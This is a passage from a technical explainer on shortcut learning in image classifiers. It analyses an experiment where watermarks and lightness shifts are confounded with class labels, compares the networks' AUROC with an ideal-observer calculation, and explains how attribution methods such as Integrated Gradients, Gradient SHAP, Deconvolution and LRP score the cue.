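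When the mark has a fixed position, a network can use just that part of the picture, and the absence of a mark there is evidence for "cat". If the position varies, the network has to detect the mark anywhere, and evidence of its absence is spread over the whole picture. A result that held only for the fixed position might depend on what photographers tend to put near the top of a picture.

The repeated training runs are necessary because two networks with the same training data can behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Such models can still differ a lot on other data, even if only the random seed differed in training. With one network per setting, a researcher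 could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the watermark.

### Shifting the lightness of whole images

The lightness study uses 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes. No picture contains both an animal and a vehicle. Clark and colleagues converted the 224 × 224-pixel images from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation, then changed only the lightness.

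They used histogram matching, which gives the lightness values a chosen distribution while keeping the pixels' ranking from darkest to brightest. The targets were beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1. Beta(α, β) has mean α/(α + β), so the average lightness is about 0.33 for darkened images, which use Beta(2, 4), 0.50 for normal images, which use Beta(3, 3), and 0.67 for lightened images, which use Beta(4, 2).

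| Setting | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 50% darkened, 50% normal | 50% lightened, 50% normal |
| Balanced | 25% darkened, 25% lightened, 50% normal | 25% darkened, 25% lightened, 50% normal |
| Baseline | all normal | all normal |

Even the "normal" images go through histogram matching. Without it, animals and vehicles might already differ in lightness, for example because more vehicles appear under an open sky, and the baseline would contain its own lightness cue. Matching also makes the cue very easy to detect, since an image's average lightness is enough to tell which group it belongs to.

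As in the watermark study, the confounded and balanced versions contain the same number of altered images. Each split has 21,000 images for training and 4,500 each for validation and testing, and there are again five splits and five starting points. A watermark indicates the wrong class in one photograph out of five, but in the confounded lightness data, a darkened image always shows an animal and a lightened one always shows a vehicle. A normal image does not indicate the class.

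### How much the cues reveal

Information theory measures how much a cue reveals in bits. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, learning the class of a photograph is worth 1 bit. In the confounded data, a marked photograph has an 80% chance of showing a dog, and the uncertainty that remains is

H(0.8) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

An unmarked photograph has an 80% chance of showing a cat, which also leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The watermark therefore provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the label, while the balanced watermark provides none. The lightness cue determines the label for half of the images and gives no information about the rest, so it provides 0.5 bits.

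The watermark alone gives an AUROC of 0.80 in the confounded data, as calculated earlier, and 0.50 in the balanced data. For lightness, the AUROC is the probability that a random vehicle image is lighter than a random animal image, counting ties as half. The vehicle image is lighter unless both have normal lightness, which happens in a quarter of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875.

How much a cue helps also depends on how much the core features already reveal about the target. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this in its definition of a spurious feature, which adds information about the target to the core features during training but not during deployment. The watermark adds nothing for a person who can already see that the animal is a dog. Clark and colleagues' networks reach an AUROC of about 0.90 without a cue, so they make enough mistakes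 for the watermark to help.

### How the networks scored

The tables below give AUROC × 100, with the standard deviation over the 25 networks. Clark and colleagues multiply the scores by 100 but print the standard deviations on the original scale from 0 to 1, so their "92.32 ± 0.006" means 92.3 ± 0.6. A spread of 0.006 points would in any case be impossibly small, because with 1,440 test photographs, sampling error alone is about 0.7 points. These are the results for the fixed-position watermark and for lightness:

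| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark or baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, confounded | 92.3 ± 0.6 | 79.0 ± 2.7 | 86.3 ± 1.3 |
| Watermark, balanced | 88.7 ± 1.5 | 88.6 ± 0.7 | 89.2 ± 0.7 |
| Watermark, none | 84.7 ± 3.3 | 87.1 ± 1.0 | 89.8 ± 1.0 |
| Lightness, confounded | 96.8 ± 0.2 | 64.3 ± 1.4 | 87.0 ± 0.9 |
| Lightness, balanced | 89.2 ± 0.8 | 89.1 ± 0.7 | 89.6 ± 0.7 |
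| Lightness, baseline | 87.5 ± 2.1 | 87.7 ± 0.8 | 89.8 ± 0.7 |

The networks trained on confounded watermarks lose 13 points when the mark stops predicting the class. The networks trained on balanced data score about 89 on all three tests, so the loss can't be due simply to the balanced test being harder. When lightness is the confounded cue instead, the loss is more than 32 points.

The confounded networks have a higher AUROC on photographs without any watermark (86.3) than on the balanced test (79.0) because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If no photograph has a watermark, its absence lowers every photograph's "dog" score by about the same amount, and the order stays the same. In the balanced test, a cat with the watermark can get a higher "dog" score than a dog without it. The AUROC of 86.3 is therefore a reasonable measure of how well these networks tell cats from dogs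 without the watermark.

The networks trained without watermarks also do worse when marks appear. Their score falls from 89.8 to 87.1 on the balanced test and to 84.7 on the confounded test, although they could not have learned that the mark goes with dogs. An unseen pattern can evidently change predictions, so a lower score on marked pictures doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a shortcut. Better evidence is that the confounded networks score higher when the watermark goes with dogs and lower when it doesn't.

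In both the balanced and the confounded test, half of the photographs have the unseen mark, so the two scores should be roughly equal if the mark only obscured the animals. The score is lower on the confounded test, where most of the marks are on dogs, which suggests that the mark also pushed predictions towards "cat" on average. The effect varied a lot between networks. The standard deviation was 3.3 points on the confounded test, compared with 1.0 on photographs without marks. D'Amour and colleagues describe this pattern. The training data did not determine how a network should respond to a watermark, so the response depended on the random seed and the split.

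Training on balanced data largely removes the problem. The balanced networks score 88.7 on the confounded test, four points higher than the networks trained without watermarks. They may have learned to subtract the watermark or to ignore it, and AUROC cannot distinguish between the two.

The other two watermark experiments gave similar results:

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
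|---|---|---|---|
| Variable position, confounded | 91.8 ± 0.8 | 79.3 ± 7.6 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |
| Variable position, balanced | 88.0 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 88.8 ± 1.1 |
| Variable position, none | 83.6 ± 3.1 | 85.0 ± 1.6 | 89.7 ± 7.7 |
| Inverted colours, confounded | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 78.2 ± 2.4 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| Inverted colours, balanced | 88.6 ± 1.7 | 88.4 ± 0.9 | 89.0 ± 0.9 |
| Inverted colours, none | 84.8 ± 3.4 | 86.8 ± 1.0 | 89.5 ± 1.1 |

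The standard deviation of 7.7 is probably a misprint. The watermark's position can't affect networks trained and tested without watermarks, and in the fixed-position experiment the same combination had a standard deviation of 1.0. The 7.6 may be a similar error, or a few of the networks may have relied on the watermark much more than others.

### Other ways to check reliance

A model may not use every cue in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, first looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, and then tests which of them the trained model relies on. Clark and colleagues' score tables provide this second step for the watermark, and there are several alternatives.

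One way to check what a model relies on is to change individual inputs and count how many predictions change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and on dog photographs, with an artificial signal such as a hospital tag added to one class. Their "spurious score" is the share of pictures that move to that class when the signal is added, among pictures that lack the signal and that the network initially assigns to another class. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

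The score is easy to understand and requires no assumption about how the network works. But it only measures the effect of adding a signal, and a network can also use the absence of one. In the confounded watermark data, a missing mark predicts "cat" as strongly as a present mark predicts "dog". Testing pairs in both directions would cover both uses.

Another approach is to design the data so that a network cannot succeed without the cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that a network may ignore an inserted mark, even one that predicts the class perfectly, if the original features are good enough. They checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the class. A network could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so a correct attribution map need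 not highlight only the background.

To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add an artificial mark according to the new label. Without the mark, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the original features don't help predict the label, so any network that does clearly better than 50% must be using the mark. They trained 100 networks this way to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, using artificial changes such as blurring, a hue shift or a watermark. Of these networks, 70% exceeded 95% test accuracy.

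This guarantees that the model relies on the cue, which Clark and colleagues' design does not. But because the labels are random, only the cue predicts them, so the task no longer resembles the horse photographs, where the classifier could use a real object, a copyright tag or both.

Clark and colleagues tested only one strength of association for each cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a design that varies the strength. The experimenters add a coloured block, with one colour per class, to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and train a separate classifier for each percentage. Each classifier's accuracy on clean images then shows how much it still uses the real content. Repeating this with the watermark could show whether reliance grows steadily with the strength of the cue or jumps at some point.

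### Comparison with an ideal observer

The score tables show that the confounded networks use the watermark, but not whether they use it more than an optimal classifier would, which is what Hermann and colleagues' shortcut bias measures. Clark and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their published scores are enough to approximate it. The predictions below are a new calculation, not results from their paper.

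The calculation uses an ideal observer, a concept from perception research that describes an observer who makes the best possible decision from the evidence available. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* describes a common test in which the observer gets one sample from each of two categories and has to say which is which. The probability of a correct answer equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), so it is directly comparable with a network's AUROC.

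The observer's evidence from the animal itself is a log-likelihood ratio L, the logarithm of how many times more likely the picture's contents are if it shows a dog than if it shows a cat. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) proved that if L follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in each class, the two curves have means of +μ and −μ and both have a variance of 2μ, so μ alone is enough to describe the evidence. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) restates the result.

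The difference between a random dog's L and a random cat's L has a mean of 2μ and a variance of 4μ. The standard formula for the AUROC of two Gaussian distributions, given in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, becomes

AUROC = Φ(2μ/√(4μ)) = Φ(√μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The confounded networks score 0.863 on photographs without watermarks, which gives √μ ≈ 1.095 and μ ≈ 1.20.

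The watermark is four times as common on dogs as on cats, so finding it adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-likelihood ratio, and not finding it subtracts the same amount. The weight in the earlier logistic regression example, where the watermark was the only feature, settled at the same value. If only the dog has the mark, its log-likelihood ratio rises by 2 ln 4 ≈ 2.77 relative to the cat's, and if only the cat has it, the dog's falls by that much.

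| Which photograph has the mark | Share of pairs, confounded test | Share of pairs, balanced test | Chance that the dog scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dog | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.991 |
| Both or neither | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.863 |
| Only the cat | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.432 |

Multiplying each share by the chance in the last column and adding the products gives a predicted AUROC of 0.928 on the confounded test and 0.787 on the balanced test. The networks scored 0.923 and 0.790.

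Lightness is simpler. A shifted image in the confounded training data is always from the same class, so the observer treats the shift as certain evidence and uses the core features only to break ties. On the confounded test, the vehicle wins outright in 75% of pairs, and the other 25% are ties. On the balanced test, the vehicle is lighter in 31.25% of pairs, darker in another 31.25%, and tied in 37.5%. With a core AUROC of 0.870, the predictions are

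confounded test: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.870 = 0.968

balanced test: 0.3125 + 0.375 × 0.870 = 0.639.

The table compares the predictions with the observed scores in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Core AUROC | Confounded test, predicted | Confounded test, observed | Balanced test, predicted | Balanced test, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, fixed position | 0.863 | 0.928 | 0.923 | 0.787 | 0.790 |
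| Watermark, variable position | 0.869 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.796 | 0.793 |
| Watermark, inverted colours | 0.859 | 0.926 | 0.922 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| Lightness | 0.870 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.639 | 0.643 |

Each row uses one measured number and the known frequencies of the cue to predict two other scores, with no fitted parameters. The largest error is 0.012, for the variable-position watermark on the confounded test. A randomly placed watermark may be harder to detect or may cover the animal more often.

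The balanced test is more informative than the confounded test about how much weight the networks give the fixed-position watermark. With half the ideal weight, the predicted AUROC would be 0.916 on the confounded test and 0.841 on the balanced test. With twice the ideal weight, it would be 0.919 and 0.700. The confounded score changes much less because it is at its maximum near the ideal weight. The observed balanced score of 0.790 corresponds to a weight of about 1.36, very close to ln 4, but this score is an average. If its core features were equally good, a network scoring one standard deviation above the average would have a weight of about 1.0, and a network scoring one standard deviation below would have a weight of about 1.7.

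So on average the networks use the watermark about as much as the training data justify, given what they have learned about cats and dogs. For lightness, the calculation cannot detect overuse, because the ideal observer is already certain of a shifted image's class. It does show that the networks use the lightness cue almost fully.

Another shortcoming of the confounded networks is that they learned the core features less well. On test photographs without watermarks, they score 0.863, compared with 0.898 for networks trained without marks. Training on marked photographs explains little of this gap, since the balanced networks trained on just as many marks and score 0.892. More likely, the cue reduced the pressure to learn about the animals, as in the earlier analysis of cues and exceptions. The choice of epoch may also have contributed, because it was based on validation photographs with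 the same confounded watermark.

A network with a core AUROC of 0.898 and the ideal weight on the watermark would score about 0.944 on the confounded test and 0.839 on the balanced test. The confounded networks score lower on both, even though the confounded test resembles their training data. Their balanced score of 0.790 is about 0.10 below that of the balanced networks. Roughly half of this gap comes from weaker core features, so removing the watermark's influence after training would not close that half.

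In the same model, accuracy can fall while AUROC stays the same. If a confounded network labels a photograph "dog" whenever its total score is above zero, then in a collection without watermarks, every photograph loses 1.39 points. The AUROC stays at 0.863, but the network would recognise only about 45% of the dogs, and its overall accuracy would be 70%, compared with 78% without the shift. Adding the mark to the photographs that it labels "cat" would change about two-thirds of them to "dog". Adebayo and colleagues would then call the network neither "spurious" nor "normal", even though it uses the cue about as much as it should. Their thresholds suit a signal that appears on every picture of a class, and a weaker cue should change fewer labels.

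All of this rests on several assumptions. The Gaussian curves are used for convenience. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that real data do not follow the two-Gaussian model, and van Leeuwen and Brümmer conclude that well-calibrated scores in their own field will not be exactly Gaussian. The lightness predictions fit at least as well without assuming Gaussian curves. Both calculations assume that the core features are as informative in altered pictures as in unaltered ones, which can't be exactly true if the watermark covers part of the animal. They also assume that a network simply adds the two kinds of evidence, and they treat the average score of 25 networks as the score of one typical network.

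A test set with the association reversed would be a stricter check of the calculation. If 80% of the cats and 20% of the dogs had the fixed-position watermark, the confounded networks should score about 0.59. If half of the vehicles were darkened and half of the animals lightened, the lightness networks should score about 0.22, far worse than guessing. Clark and colleagues did not run these tests, which would require new versions of the test images but no new training.

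## Computing attribution maps and scoring a region

Clark and colleagues used AUROC on several versions of the test set to show that the confounded networks use the watermark. An attribution map requires only a trained network and one photograph. They compared maps from five methods, each with its own rule for scoring pixels. Some of these rules multiply by the pixel's stored value, so the way a computer codes brightness can affect how important a watermark appears.

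### Integrated Gradients

The simplest score for a pixel is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that pixel, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. This fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

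Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For real networks, software replaces the integral with an average over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough.

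The main guarantee is completeness, which means the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). A pixel that has no effect on the function gets a score of zero. Two networks with the same output for every input also get the same map, whatever their internal structure. This property is called implementation invariance.

Other methods can meet these requirements and still give different scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output change of 1 to the first input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, attributes 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each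 of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Haufe and colleagues consider such axioms meaningful sanity checks, but say they do not define a correct explanation.

### Baseline and colour coding

In a linear model, the gradient for a pixel is its weight w everywhere on the path, so the score is

w × (x − x′).

With a weight of 0.5 and a black baseline of 0, a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets a score of 0.45. Suppose we store the same picture with 1 as black and 0 as white. The pixel's value becomes 0.1, and a model with the same predictions needs a weight of −0.5 and a larger constant term. If the baseline is still 0, the score becomes −0.05, which has the opposite sign and a ninth of the size, even though the picture and the predictions haven't changed.

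This happens because a baseline of 0 now means white. If we recode the baseline as well, black becomes 1 and the score is −0.5 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.45 again. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance. The score still changes if the software uses a baseline of zero whatever the coding.

The choice matters when a watermark brightens the picture. At its most opaque, the watermark raises a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.9. With a weight of 0.5 and a zero baseline, the pixel's score rises from 0.25 to 0.45. In the inverted coding, the same watermark lowers the pixel from 0.5 to 0.1, and the size of its score falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The inverted-colour experiment tests for this effect in real networks.

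Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. They shifted the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's constant terms to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had identical weights, outputs and gradients. Integrated Gradients still gave different maps for the two networks with a zero baseline, but gave the same map when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. The darkest-value baseline failed when they added a chequered pattern to every image instead of a constant.

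Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects and usually gives an output near zero. But objects can also be black, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline value cannot distinguish a missing feature from a real one with that value. A black cat's fur would get scores of zero even if the network recognised the cat by its colour. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) describes the same bias, in which a black baseline favours white pixels and neglects black ones.

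Hue further complicates attribution in the lightness study, whose networks receive hue, lightness and saturation. Hue is circular, so values near 0 and near 1 are both red. With a zero baseline, a red pixel with a hue of 0.99 can get a large hue score, while an almost identical red pixel with a hue of 0.01 gets almost none.

### Gradient SHAP

One way to avoid a single arbitrary baseline is to use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average Integrated Gradients over baselines from the training data. They call this expected gradients:

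score of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where each term uses a random training image x′ and a random α between 0 and 1. In a linear model, the score is w times the difference between the pixel and its average over the training images. If that average is 0.5, the pixel in the earlier example gets 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.20 in the normal coding and −0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.20 in the inverted one. The coding no longer matters, because the baselines change with it.

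Gradient SHAP uses this formula and can also add random noise to the input. It is named after Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds over the orders in which they could join. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page, Gradient SHAP's scores approximate Shapley values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between input and baseline. Photographs don't meet the first condition, because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent on each other.

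Clark and colleagues used Captum, an attribution library, with a single baseline of zero and the default settings of five random samples and no added noise. With these settings, Gradient SHAP is a rough estimate of Integrated Gradients from five random points on the path. It is therefore just as sensitive to colour coding, and agreement between the two methods is not independent evidence. The estimate is right on average, but its absolute values tend to be too large wherever the gradient changes sign along the path, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling.

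### Deconvolution

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed Deconvolution to show which pattern in an image made a particular unit inside a network respond. A convolutional network filters small patches of the image, sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function) and keeps the largest value in each small block (max pooling). Deconvolution works backwards through these operations:

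1. Put each value back in the position where max pooling found the largest value. The recorded positions are called switches.
2. Set negative values in the backward signal to zero.
3. Apply the same filters in reverse.

As an attribution method, Deconvolution starts from the network's output instead of an internal unit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that its filtering step is the same as for ordinary gradients. The two methods differ at the ReLU, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU if the unit was active for the image, whereas Deconvolution passes a value if the backward signal itself is positive. Suppose three units have inputs of 2, −1 and 3 and receive backward signals of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.7. The ordinary gradient passes on 0.5, 0 and −0.7, while Deconvolution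 passes on 0.5, 0.4 and 0.

The photograph therefore affects the map only through the switches. The method uses no baseline and does not multiply by brightness. It also does not guarantee that the scores add up to a particular total, or that a pixel that changed the output gets a nonzero score. Zeiler and Fergus argue that the maps implicitly show which parts of an image distinguish the classes, because the network learned its filters by telling the classes apart.

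### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced the horse maps. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines it by a conservation law. Each unit gets a relevance score, and the scores in every layer should add up to the output f(x), so each unit has to pass on all the relevance it receives.

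Suppose unit i sends zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, whose total input is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is a constant called the bias. The ε rule divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ.

The small number ε has the same sign as zⱼ and prevents division by zero. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contribute 3 and −2, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −2 when ε is negligible. If they contribute 3 and −2.99, they receive 300 and −299. Setting ε to 0.09 reduces these to 30 and −29.9, but their sum is then only 0.1, so 90% of the relevance is lost. The bias can also absorb relevance, so the conservation law holds only approximately in practice.

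The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1.

Here zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, including a positive bias, and zⱼ⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. Clark and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1. Contributions of 3 and −2 then receive 2 and −1, as do contributions of 3 and −2.99. The scores stay moderate without an ε, but the ratio between positive and negative evidence is fixed.

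Neither rule requires a baseline, but *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* notes that LRP can be read as implicitly using a baseline of zero, because every contribution is a product with the input. LRP also lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that compute the same function but get different LRP scores.

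The following table shows the results of all five methods for a linear model with two pixels. The bright pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, and the grey one has a value of 0.5 and a weight of −0.2. The output is 0.35 in both codings.

| Method | Bright pixel | Grey pixel | Bright pixel, inverted coding | Grey pixel, inverted coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
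| Gradient SHAP, zero baseline | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Deconvolution | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| LRP-ε, tiny ε | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.70 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.18 |

In absolute value, Integrated Gradients attributes 4.5 times as much importance to the bright pixel as to the grey one under the normal coding, but only half as much under the inverted coding. Deconvolution gives a ratio of 2.5 under both codings because it returns the weights. LRP-αβ gives a ratio of 2 under both, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

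### Scoring the watermark and the lightness channel

Clark and colleagues reduce each map to a single number, the relative importance on the watermark (RIW). They take the absolute value of every score and average the three colour channels, which gives one value a for each pixel. Then

RIW = (mean of a over the watermark's pixels) / (mean of a over all pixels).

Since the watermark covers 12.1% of the pixels, an RIW of 1 means it holds 12.1% of all absolute attribution, and an RIW of 2 means 24.2%. In the second case, pixels outside the watermark get 0.86 times the overall average, so pixels inside it get about 2.3 times as much on average as those outside. If all the attribution were on the watermark, RIW would be 8.3.

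In the lightness study, the relative importance on lightness (RIL) is the total absolute attribution to the lightness channel divided by the average total across the three channels. It ranges from 0 to 3. An RIL of 1 means that lightness has a third of the attribution, and an RIL of 2 means it has two thirds.

These scores make thousands of maps comparable, but they leave out information, including whether each pixel's attribution is positive or negative. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. If half of the watermark's pixels score +1 and half score −1, their total contribution is zero, but RIW is the same as if they all scored +1. The sign could be useful here, because a mark the network has learned as a cue for "dog" should push the output towards "dog". Clark and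 colleagues discarded it because they wanted a measure of importance that was not tied to one class.

Averaging absolute values over the channels has a similar effect. If a pixel scores 0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue, its scores sum to 0, but their average absolute value is 0.2.

Dividing by the average over the image removes differences in overall scale between networks and methods, but it also means that RIW can change when the scores on the mark do not. Suppose every pixel has an absolute score of 1, so RIW is 1. If the scores outside the mark fall to 0.5, RIW rises to 1.78. A network that has learned less about the animals than another might therefore have a higher RIW even if it uses the watermark no more.

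### Controls that ignore the model

To judge whether an RIW of 1.6 is evidence that the network relies on the watermark, we need to know what RIW a map with no information about the network would get. Clark and colleagues used two such maps.

One is the raw image, with each pixel's value as its score. If a photograph is uniformly mid-grey and the watermark raises the pixels it covers from 0.5 to 0.85, the raw image has an RIW of 0.85/0.542, or about 1.57. In the inverted coding, the marked pixels have a value of 0.15 and the RIW is about 0.33.

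The other is the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector. It adds up a pixel's four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a uniform area, the result is zero. If a pixel and three of its neighbours have a value of 0.9 and the fourth neighbour has 0.5, the result is −0.4. Inverting the colours changes the sign of the result but not its absolute value. The two controls can therefore help separate sensitivity to edges from sensitivity to stored pixel values.

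Resembling one of these controls does not prove that a method ignores the network, since a network may use edges to recognise a cat. But each control has the same score in the confounded, balanced and no-watermark settings. If a method's average RIW on the same photographs differs between settings, the difference must come from the networks.

What the watermark covers also varies from photograph to photograph. If a dog's head is near the top of the picture, the area may have a high RIW even without a mark. Clark and colleagues therefore used the paired test photographs to calculate

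Δ = RIW with the mark − RIW without it.

If RIW is 2.0 with the mark and 1.3 without it, Δ is 0.7. The subtraction removes much of the photograph's influence, but Δ still combines the effect of the mark's brightness and edges with any effect of learning. To isolate the effect of learning, we need to compare Δ between networks from different training settings. Even then, Δ can understate reliance on a fixed-position mark, because the confounded networks can also use the mark's absence. A good map might therefore highlight the area in both versions of the photograph, and the subtraction would cancel the shared highlighting.

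### Randomising the network

Before controlled watermark experiments, researchers commonly tested attribution methods by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the map changed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. They compared each new map with the original, mainly by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance.

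Plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of Deconvolution that also blocks the signal at inactive units, hardly changed. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the maps kept their signs, but maps of absolute values remained similar. The outline of a bird was still visible in them after several blocks of layers had random weights.

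Multiplication by the input explains much of this. If the gradients are random and follow the same normal distribution at every pixel, a pixel with a value of 0.9 gets a larger absolute score than one with a value of 0.1 about 93% of the time, even though the network has learned nothing. RIW also uses absolute values, so it discards the sign, which is the part of the map that changed most in this test.

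Adebayo and colleagues also showed another way that edges can appear in a map, even when the network is untrained. In a network with one random filter followed by a ReLU, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map can look like an edge drawing.

In a separate test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. The Integrated Gradients maps changed, especially in sign, but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. This test is closer to the watermark comparison because it changes the relationship between images and labels, though for every feature at once.

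Later work disputed what the randomisation test shows. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how the weights are randomised and how similarity is measured. Every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the task matters too. If an image contains one object on an empty background, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The redesigned test used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

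*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original test to a new type of image network and took the low similarity after randomisation as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It can rule out a map that stays the same when the weights become random, because such a map cannot show what the network learned from a watermark. A map that changes depends on the weights in some way, but it may still look the same for a network that learned the watermark as a cue and one trained with it equally often in both classes.

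## Where the maps point in controlled experiments

The cat and dog study tests whether a map distinguishes a predictive cue from noise. It runs the same watermarked photograph through networks trained with the watermark as a cue, with it as noise, or without it. Clark and colleagues compare five explanations for a high score on the watermark, four of which predict a particular pattern across the three training settings.

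### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predicted attribution on the watermark in marked test photographs.

| Explanation | Confounded | Balanced | No-watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness: the mark predicts the class | high | low | low |
| Suppression: the mark helps the network clean up other pixels | high | high, perhaps slightly less | low |
| Novelty: the mark is new to the network | low | low | high |
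| Salience: the mark stands out in the picture | high | high | high |

The explanations also make different predictions for photographs without the mark. If informativeness drives the maps, the confounded networks' scores should be similar with and without a fixed-position mark, because its absence indicates "cat" as reliably as its presence indicates "dog". If salience drives them, scores should be much higher with the mark than without it in every setting.

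The fifth explanation, a mixture of these or something else, fits almost any result, so it gains support only when the others fail.

### The watermark results

These are the mean RIW scores for cat photographs with the fixed-position mark. An RIW of 1 means that the marked area gets the same attribution per pixel as the whole picture.

| Map | Confounded | Balanced | No-watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
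| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
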